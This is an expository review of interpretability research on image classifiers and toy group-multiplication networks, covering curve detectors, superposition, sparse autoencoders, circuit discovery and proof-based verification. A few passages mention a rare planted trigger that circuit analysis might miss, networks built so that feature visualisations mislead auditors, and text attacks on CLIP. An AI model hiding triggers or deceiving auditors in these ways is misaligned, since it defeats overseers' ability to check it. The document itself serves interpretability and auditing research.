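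The number would mean little without a comparison to the network's accuracy with all ten neurons set to zero. Ten neurons are about a thousandth of InceptionV1's total, so removing them might hardly change its accuracy, and then almost any replacement would seem to work. The substitution is strong evidence only if removing the neurons noticeably lowers accuracy and the hand-written ones restore it. A more sensitive test would record the activations of the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer, which depend on curves more directly than the label does.

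Olah and colleagues outline seven lines of evidence about curve detectors. Together, these establish what the neurons detect and how, in more detail than for perhaps any other neurons in an image classifier. But none of the seven, as outlined, consists of removing a curve detector and recording the label the classifier then gives, so they show much less about what the neurons contribute to the classifier's answers.

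### What the weights add, and what they cost

Even so, the weights can distinguish neurons that a heat map can't. Suppose a second made-up neuron adds 1 for an edge of any angle at each of its three positions. Like the arch detector, it scores 3 for an arch. Hiding any one of the three edges lowers either neuron's score by 1, so a heat map made by hiding parts of the picture would look the same for both and mark the whole arch. But we can calculate from the weights that for an inverted arch the arch detector outputs 0 while the other neuron still outputs 3.

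Showing both neurons an inverted arch would also reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of that test, as with the patchy snow. Each of the three positions can contain one of four edges or none, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible pictures. The twelve weights in the table determine the detector's response to all of them. The weights also allow predictions about changes to the network. For example, setting the negative weights to zero should make the detector start responding to inverted arches. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits falsifiable because they make such predictions.

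Nobody can work out every response of the real curve detectors on paper. The researchers could predict how the neurons respond to a broad class of images, but they learned about the sensitivity to barely visible changes from experiments. The evidence also wouldn't necessarily reveal a rare second function. Olah and colleagues say only that any other cause must be rare or weak. This is a significant limitation for anyone hoping to use circuits as a safety check, because a person who planted a trigger in a network would want it to be rare.

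The work also took months, though the researchers had expected to understand the family in a week. The circuit's roughly 50,000 weights are 0.7% of the network's total, so the rest of InceptionV1 would amount to about 135 more circuits of that size. Many would be harder to explain, because features such as dog heads don't form families of rotated copies. The researchers say that they understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, and that a few seconds with a feature visualisation and some photographs are usually enough to see a neuron family's main function. They spent the months checking the details. But someone relying on a first glance might mistake a fur detector for a dog-head detector, so a regulator or a hospital would probably want the detailed check.

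The effort would be easier to justify if the results carried over from one network to another. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, and in networks trained on pictures of places. They suspect that similar features and circuits form in many networks, but describe their evidence as anecdotal. Finding similar neurons in two networks doesn't show that the weights are similar, so to reuse the explanation, someone would have to trace the circuit in each new network and check that it works the same way.

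### The curves that were missing

The ten neurons don't cover the circle evenly. A plot of their responses by angle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons help fill these gaps, but they respond to curves at two quite different angles, so they are hard to describe as detectors of one thing.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied this layer again using sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as sums of a few features from a larger set. A feature can combine several neurons, so the method can find features that no single neuron represents. Gorton trained on the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, with eight times as many features as neurons, and tested the features on the same kind of artificial curves as before.

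Some of the features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at angles those neurons didn't cover. The network had therefore been representing those curves too, but researchers couldn't see this by examining one neuron at a time.

Gorton also decomposed one of the double-curve neurons, mainly into two features for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature came from a flaw in the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it is harder to regard features as parts of the network when they change with a setting the researcher chose.

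Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that offers examples rather than a systematic defence. Its evidence, drawn from photographs, feature visualisations and artificial curves, concerns what activates the features. The paper does not cover which weights build the new curve detectors or what later layers do with them, so in that respect it is less complete than the account it corrects.

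In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, go further and question whether there are separate curve detectors. They argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are slices of a single continuous representation of angle, and that the method produces the large number of separate features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can assign only one direction in activation space to each feature, so it has to cut a circle into pieces. Fel and colleagues instead let each feature use a block of several directions, and a single block stayed active for curves at every angle.

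They gave the block 16 dimensions and examined how it used them. As a curve turns through a full circle, its angle θ returns to where it started, so the block's contribution to the activations must repeat as well. Any repeating pattern of this kind can be written as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = c + (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + (a₃ cos 3θ + b₃ sin 3θ) + …

Here m(θ) is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and c, a₁, b₁ and so on are fixed lists of the same length. The first wave repeats every 360°, the second every 180° and the third every 120°. They account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation, or 89% together. A sum of enough waves can describe any repeating pattern, so the finding is that just three account for most of the variation. Fel and colleagues report that this is far from what a random baseline gives.

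A few waves could produce neurons that look separate, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a neuron's activation before the cut-off is cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ. It is 3 when θ is 0°, about 1.4 at 30°, 0 at 45°, and −1 at both 90° and 180°. After the cut-off, the neuron responds to curves within 45° of its preferred angle and hardly at all to others, much like a curve detector. Replacing θ with θ − 36° gives the next of ten evenly spaced neurons. By the usual rules for sines and cosines, that neuron is another weighted sum of the same six quantities, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ. These six are therefore enough to produce all ten neurons, and any neuron whose preferred angle falls between theirs.

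This could also explain an earlier observation by Olah's team that some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180° rather than every 360°. According to Fel and colleagues, those neurons read from the second wave, which is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°.

Under the new account, the ten neurons still respond to the curves that the researchers reported, the weights are still arranged in the shape of a curve, and the hand-written network still works. But within six years, the list of parts for the best-studied neurons in the network has changed from ten neurons to a larger set of features and then to one continuous circle. Fel and colleagues' evidence on InceptionV1 shows how the layer represents angle. To show that the circle is also the unit the network uses, researchers would need to change a curve's position on it, leave everything else alone, and check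 whether the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer respond as predicted.

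## The car detector and neurons that respond to unrelated things

The double-curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond to the same shape at two angles. Some neurons deeper in the network respond to unrelated things, which makes it much harder to work out an explanation from the weights. In the best-known example, those things are cars and dogs.

### From wheels and windows to dogs

A neuron in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, detects cars. Its weights are about as easy to interpret as those of the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that it uses window and wheel detectors from earlier layers, and responds to windows at the top of the image patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. From this we can predict that an upside-down car should activate the neuron much less.

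In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of building a better car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing each feature across many neurons and using each neuron for several features. This produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that all three share.

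The network seems able to tell cars from dogs, since mixed4c has a separate car detector. Neurons that respond to both appear one layer later. Olah and colleagues believe that this mixing, called superposition, saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and has to represent dogs, cats and cars. A dog activates n₁, a cat activates n₂, and a car activates both. Three units in the next layer can then separate them:

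dog = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

cat = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Dog unit | Cat unit | Car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The network correctly identifies a dog, a cat or a car on its own. But a dog next to a cat produces the same activations as a car, so the network detects a car and misses both animals. With a dog next to a car, it detects both but counts the car twice. Such errors are called interference, and they do little harm if the training photographs rarely show two of these objects together.

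Larger layers can represent more features with little interference. A feature's direction is the pattern of activations it produces across the layer, and two features don't interfere if their directions are perpendicular. A layer of n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. With 500 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√500, or 4%, so a feature with a strength of 1 would change the reading for another by only about 0.04.

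The example also shows how superposition can mislead a researcher who interprets one neuron at a time. If the researcher's photographs included few cars, they would label n₁ "dog" and n₂ "cat". The car unit has a weight of +1 from each, so it would look like a pet detector. Removing a neuron could also mislead the researcher, because without n₁, a car activates only n₂ and the next layer classifies the car as a cat.

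A neuron's weights can be hard to interpret even when all of its meanings are known. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. Olah's method of reading weights works best when each unit detects one thing.

### Whether people can read single units

If superposition is common, people should have trouble saying what a single unit responds to. This trouble might lessen as networks grow, because a larger network has more units to spare. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks. The largest, a ConvNeXt, had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as the smallest, InceptionV1. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on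 400 million.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to choose which of two more photographs activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time. In another version, the examples were optimised images from feature visualisation. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people took part.

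People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Optimised images helped less. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs in the test, the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder.

The 80% score came from an easy version of the test, in which people chose between the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, scores fell sharply, and with optimised images they were close to chance. People could recognise what activates a unit most, but this told them little about its ordinary behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes each feature has its own unit, so it doesn't show whether combinations of units would be easier to interpret.

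The poor scores for optimised images matter because much of the work on InceptionV1 relies on these images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined them more directly in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the units that produce InceptionV1's label scores, because we know what those units are supposed to detect. For each label, they compared how the optimised image and photographs activated earlier layers. On their scale, 1 means the activations are as similar as those for two photographs with the same label, and 0 means they are as similar as those for two photographs with different labels.

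In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored about 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes natural photographs.

This finding is less damaging for the curve detectors than for neurons deep in the network, such as the dog-head detector, because researchers had plenty of other evidence for the curve detectors.

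Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the network, optimised images can't guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a unit's activation for a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. An optimised image shows roughly where the activation is highest but gives little information about it elsewhere. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1. The first outputs the brightness itself. The second outputs 0 up to a brightness of 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1. Both have the same optimised image, a white pixel, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0.

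They also built networks whose optimised images show whatever the builder wants while the labels hardly change, so an auditor can't rely on these images if a company might have tampered with the network. They advise using optimised images to suggest hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other means.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main remedy for superposition is to stop treating neurons as the units of explanation and to use the features found by sparse autoencoders, as Gorton did with curves. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network. Its input is the list x of the layer's activations at one position in an image. It computes a longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

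z = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

A and D are tables of weights, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training chooses A, D, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once, and λ sets by how much. In this version, researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions. Many newer versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

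In the example with two neurons, a car gives activations of (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe these as a dog of strength 1 plus a cat of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or as one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations, so the loss for cars is lower with the single feature. The autoencoder would describe a dog next to a cat in the same way. Although that photograph contains no car, the description would match how the network processes it, since the next layer also treats it as a car.

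The method produces a list of unnamed directions. Researchers usually name each one by looking at the photographs that activate it most, so a feature's name can be wrong for the same reasons as a neuron's. The features also depend on the size of the list and on the penalty.

More seriously, the features can change when nothing relevant has changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B and varied only the autoencoders' random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% of these were shared between runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

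*Archetypal SAE* (2025) also reports instability in large vision models and proposes reducing it by tying the features' directions to the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the resulting stability is an artifact. The runs started from the same directions, so their agreement at the end doesn't show that training produced it. Directions that stay close to the average activation will also look alike, whatever the autoencoder has learned.

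*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features matter little individually and tend to lie in the same regions of activation space in every run. Two runs may therefore divide the same region differently, much as an ordinary autoencoder cuts the circle of curve angles into arbitrary pieces.

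The features found in vision models are often recognisable. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to DINOv3, a large vision model, and recovered objects and animal body parts without using labels. The method matched human categories better than older methods on almost every measure.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared features with neurons in every layer of a vision transformer. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated how interpretable each feature or neuron was, without knowing which it was. Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer, though features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than other features. The ratings relied on photographs and the patches that activated a feature most, not on optimised images.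 This is progress since 2023, but calling a feature interpretable is easier than predicting which photographs will activate it, so the result doesn't show that people would do well on the harder versions of Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Each layer of a vision transformer has attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and a feed-forward block, which processes each patch separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

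For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream in three such networks and labelled 6,600 features by hand. To find a circuit for a photograph, a program starts with the features in the last layer that most affect the label's score, then works backwards, choosing the features in each layer that most affect those already chosen. In one network, the circuit for a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green, followed by features for round shapes in layer 6, features for round fruits in layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The method also found a curve circuit much like the one in InceptionV1, built from colour contrasts, lines and simpler curves.

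The table gives results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Faithfulness is the share of the label's score that the circuit preserves on its own. "Causality" is how much the activations of later features in the circuit fall when the researchers remove the earlier ones.

| | Standard transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, circuits of features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
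| Faithfulness, circuits of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, circuits of features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The circuits account for the label scores well, but the connections within them are less complete. Removing a circuit's earlier features only roughly halves the activations of its later ones, so much of what drives them seems to lie outside the circuit. The method also doesn't explain what the attention heads and feed-forward blocks do. It averages each feature over the whole image, so it could show that a car circuit contains wheels and windows, but not that the windows have to be above the wheels.

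The same method can expose a shortcut. The transformer's circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti as well as features for wheels and containers, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. The researchers removed one shortcut feature for each of seven labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the network's ability to distinguish the real object from photographs showing only the shortcut rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But other researchers had already reported shortcuts for all seven labels, and the photographs were chosen to contain them. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can use the circuits to locate and repair a known shortcut, which is easier than finding an unsuspected one.

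Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the output of each feed-forward block from sparse features in that layer and earlier ones. They then replaced the blocks' outputs with these predictions. Replacing the last few blocks of a CLIP model made almost no difference. Replacing all of them at every position reduced its accuracy on 100 ImageNet labels from 80.4% to 68.9%, because small errors built up from layer to layer. Accuracy fell less in a CLIP model that uses smaller patches, from 84.3% to 80.9%. The method does not replace the attention heads, so it does not explain what they compute.

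The circuits in *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) include attention heads, but they connect whole heads and feed-forward blocks rather than readable features. To test a connection, the researchers replace what passes along it with the corresponding activations from a copy of the photograph in which software has painted out the object. If the label's score barely changes, they drop the connection. In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their class almost perfectly.

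They also found circuits for the weakness that made CLIP classify an apple with a "phone" label as a phone. Suppressing the circuits' response to large added text cut the success rate of such attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. This is good evidence that the circuits help cause the weakness, but it doesn't show what any head in them computes.

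The method would also be a poor way to check whether a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The painted-out copy keeps its background, so a connection that carries only information about the background makes no difference to the test and is left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for the object, but someone worried about shortcuts would want to keep those connections.

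Circuits also depend on the photographs researchers use to find them. In Żukowska and colleagues' work, two circuits for the same class shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by rerunning the search many times on random subsets of the photographs and keeping only the parts that nearly every run includes. If each photograph has a chance p of being left out and a part needs a share τ of the votes, the decision to include it is guaranteed to survive any r changes to the photographs, where

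r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the program can try only some of the possible subsets. For "African crocodile", the procedure dropped a unit that responded to birds, and the smaller circuit was more accurate. But a stable circuit can still contain a shortcut. If every photograph of a wolf contained snow, for example, a snow detector would win nearly every vote.

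### How much of a classifier anyone has explained

The curve circuit makes up 0.7% of InceptionV1's weights. The dog-head and car circuits add to this share, but Olah and colleagues describe them in much less detail, and in 2020 they said they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Olah's estimate of about 3,000 understood neurons doesn't measure how many circuits are understood, because one can know what a neuron detects without knowing how the network computes it. For vision transformers, programs can now produce a circuit for any ImageNet class, but either its components have no stated meaning or the explanation leaves out the attention heads. If explaining a network means stating what each part computes and how the parts connect, probably a few percent at most of even the best-studied image classifier has been explained.

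## Two circuit explanations of the same kind of network that disagreed

Researchers who look inside a network can still reach the wrong explanation, or only part of the right one. In the clearest case, two teams studied the same kind of small network, trained on the same mathematical task. Each published a detailed circuit explanation backed by interventions, but the two explanations described different algorithms.

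### Multiplying shuffles

There are six ways to reorder three cards in a row, counting the one that leaves them in place. Doing one of these shuffles and then another always has the same effect as a single shuffle from the six, and each shuffle has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group, and call doing one operation after another multiplication.

The networks learned to multiply the 120 shuffles of five cards. The input is a pair of shuffles, and the output is a score for each of the 120 possible results, much as an image classifier scores its labels. That makes 14,400 possible inputs, and anyone can work out the right answer to each. The network has a single layer of 128 internal units. Each unit has a number L for every first shuffle and a number R for every second shuffle:

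activation = max(0, L(first shuffle) + R(second shuffle))

The score for each possible result is a weighted sum of these activations, plus a bias.

### Matrices or card positions

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix here is a table of numbers that describes a movement. The six shuffles of three cards correspond to the six movements that put an equilateral triangle back on its own outline: turns by 0°, 120° and 240°, and three flips. Multiplying the matrices for two movements gives the matrix for doing one after the other. A representation is a set of matrices that matches a group in this way.

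On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two shuffles and multiplies them. To compare the product with each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal of the result. If the candidate is right, the movements cancel and the triangle ends where it started. The diagonal adds up to 2 cos θ for a turn by θ and to 0 for a flip. The right answer therefore scores 2 cos 0° = 2, an answer that is off by a turn scores 2 cos 120° = −1, and one that is off by a flip scores 0.

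Chughtai and colleagues compared a trained network's scores with the scores that each basic representation of the five-card shuffles predicts. The correlation was 0.767 for a representation with 4 by 4 matrices, 0.509 for one that records only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and zero for the others. The first two patterns together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The researchers also removed parts of the network's activations. Removing the part that corresponds to the 4 by 4 matrix of the product of the two shuffles raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Spreading the scores evenly over all 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79. Removing the parts for the two separate shuffles made no difference.

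Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and concluded that the network keeps track of where cards go. Suppose a unit has to detect whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 3. The first shuffle moves that card to some place p. The second shuffle moves a card into place 3 from some place q. The card from place 1 ends up in place 3 only if p and q are the same. A unit can test this with the following numbers:

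| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, if the first shuffle moves the card to this place (p) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| R, if the second shuffle takes a card from this place (q) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

L and R add up to zero exactly when p and q match. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. The cut-off sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second unit with all the signs reversed. Both units are zero only if the card lands in place 3. For five cards, there are 25 questions about whether a given card lands in a given place, and the answers identify every shuffle.

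Such a unit gives the same number to all first shuffles that move the card to the same place. These shuffles form a coset. Stander and colleagues found this pattern, for cosets of various kinds, in nearly all units of 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six. Removing the units without the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

Stander and colleagues also replaced the cut-off at zero with the absolute value, which ignores the sign of the sum. On their account this should help, because one unit can then do what previously took two. The average loss fell to less than a millionth of its previous value. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the even-or-odd representation.

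The network's scores can't settle the matter. For three cards, a network that multiplied matrices and one that counted correctly placed cards would rank the six candidates identically:

| Candidate answer | Score from matrices | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The right shuffle | 2 | 3 |
| Two shuffles that are off by a turn | −1 | 0 |
| Three shuffles that are off by a flip | 0 | 1 |

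The count is always the matrix score plus 1, so the two correlate perfectly. Stander and colleagues argue similarly that, for the larger groups, a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those predicted by the matrix account, even if it never multiplies matrices.

### Corners of a triangle

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how each unit uses the matrices and found that the matrices move a small set of points into one another's places. For three cards, the points are the corners of the triangle. If a triangle with sides of length 4 stands on its base, its corners are at horizontal positions −2, 0 and 2, which are the numbers in the made-up unit above. The unit's number for a shuffle is the horizontal position where one particular corner lands.

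Both teams had therefore described the individual units correctly. The corner's position comes from the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues' account requires. It also depends only on where the corner lands, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset.

Neither team had explained how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues treated the cut-off, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box. Stander and colleagues didn't explain why a unit uses −2, 0 and 2 when many other numbers would also cancel at the right times, and they left the output weights largely unspecified. Wu and colleagues fill these gaps with an account in which the network has at least one unit for every pair of points, all these units measure position along the same direction, and each unit's pair determines its output weights.

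This also solves the first paper's puzzle of why networks learn one representation with 4 by 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 units respectively.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds some theoretical support. It proves that training drives each unit of a similar network towards a single basic representation and, within that representation, towards an especially simple pattern of weights that Wu and colleagues had also observed. The proof concerns networks that square the sum L + R instead of replacing negative values with zero.

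### The same results from a 53-hour clock

Stander and colleagues had said they became confident in their account only after intervening. Wu and colleagues checked how much those interventions could show by repeating them on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. A 12-hour clock divides into even and odd hours, which are cosets. Since 53 is prime, a 53-hour clock has no such division, so networks trained on it can't be using exact cosets.

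| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value instead of the cut-off | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing the cut-off with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. The coset account had passed its tests, but a false account of the network would have passed them too. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions could have given strong evidence against the coset account but give only weak evidence for it.

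Clock addition may be a less clean comparison than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on it use "approximate cosets" and are therefore similar to networks trained on shuffles. If so, the matching results are less surprising, but the interventions still can't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

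### An explanation that shortens a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, the compact proof, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). An explanation does well on this test if it yields a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy that is close to the true value and takes less computation than trying every input.

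A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it then calculates a margin M and an error E. M is how far the right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer in the idealised network. E is an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that margin by deviating from the idealised one.

guaranteed accuracy = share of inputs for which M > E

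Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer a score of 7, so M = 3. If E = 2, the right answer must also score highest in the real network. If E = 4, the program can't guarantee that the right answer scores highest, even if it does. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how far the real network is from the idealised one.

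In Wu and colleagues' account, symmetry gives the right answer the same lead for every pair of shuffles, so a single run of the idealised network is enough to compute M for all 14,400 pairs. They tested the method on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
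| Wu and colleagues' account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' account, the 55 networks it seems to fit | 91.7% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks lacked units for some pairs of points or measured positions along different directions. They discovered these departures by studying networks with poor guarantees, so the 91.7% partly reflects how the networks were sorted. Still, all 100 networks fit both of the older descriptions, so anyone relying on those would have wrongly thought they understood every network, as the failed proofs showed.

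The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program has to use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The 0.75 seconds also doesn't include finding the points and assigning units to them.

Gross and colleagues' example shows how much computation an explanation can save. They trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ operations and showed an accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the network's structure took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31%. An even shorter proof guaranteed only 70.2%.

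The main obstacle is the part of a network that the explanation treats as noise. A proof has to assume that the noise from each component combines in the worst possible way, and the resulting error bound quickly grows until the guarantee is worthless. An image classifier has many more layers in which this could happen. It also has no formula for the right answer, since nobody can specify every arrangement of pixels that counts as a photograph of a wolf.

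### Activation patching and the choice of measure

Most circuit claims therefore rest on interventions, often on activation patching. The researcher takes an input x, such as a photograph of a wolf, and an altered version x′, such as the same photograph with the wolf painted out. They run the network on x′ but set the activation of one part, k, to the value it had for x:

Δ(k) = F(output for x′ with part k set to its value for x) − F(output for x′)

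F is whatever the researcher decides to measure, and a large Δ suggests that k contributes to the behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues used the same procedure in reverse to find their circuits for vision transformers.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the ranking of parts can depend on whether F is a label's score or its probability. Suppose a classifier with two labels converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, so that the probability of "wolf" depends only on the difference between the two scores.

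| | Score for "wolf" | Score for "husky" | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After patching unit j | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| After patching unit k | 1 | −1 | 88% |

Unit j changes the score for "wolf" by 2 but doesn't change its probability, while unit k raises the probability by 38 percentage points without changing the score. Unit j might respond to any dog-like animal, while k helps to tell wolves from huskies. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who reported only one would leave one of the units out of the circuit.

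A large Δ for each part also doesn't show that a set of parts is the right circuit. Researchers also check whether the set as a whole is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and they may require it to be minimal, so that it contains nothing superfluous. If "mismatch" is the difference between the circuit's behaviour and the full network's, then for every part k:

mismatch(circuit without k) > mismatch(circuit)

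Which circuit is minimal depends on the inputs. In network C, the toy wolf detector, h₁ handles wolves on snow and h₂ handles wolves on bare ground. On the snowy pictures, h₁ alone is a minimal circuit, and adding h₂ would make it non-minimal. On all four pictures, the minimal circuit contains both h₁ and h₂.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with the inputs and the measure fixed, more than one circuit in a network can pass. Suppose a network has two identical units that each output 1 for a wolf and 0 otherwise, and it answers "wolf" if their sum is above 0.5. Either unit alone gives the right label for every picture, so each is a sufficient and minimal circuit. Removing either one changes no labels, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither was necessary.

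Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that this problem may be fundamental because several different circuits, or several interpretations of the network, can match the same behaviour equally well. If so, even the most carefully collected evidence would not determine a single explanation.

Causal abstraction offers a more exact standard. It compares the network with a simpler causal model by means of a map, τ, which translates activations into the model's variables. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always agree:

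output of the network with activations set to h = output of the model with its variable set to τ(h)

For network C, the simpler model could have one variable, W, which is 1 if there is a wolf and 0 if there isn't, and output W. The map is τ(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + h₂. Copying both activations from a wolf on snow into the run on an empty field raises the network's output to 1, as setting W to 1 does in the model. The network and the model agree for the activations that all four pictures produce. But the same model describes network A, which passes on the wolf input directly, so the model doesn't show that C has trouble with patchy snow.

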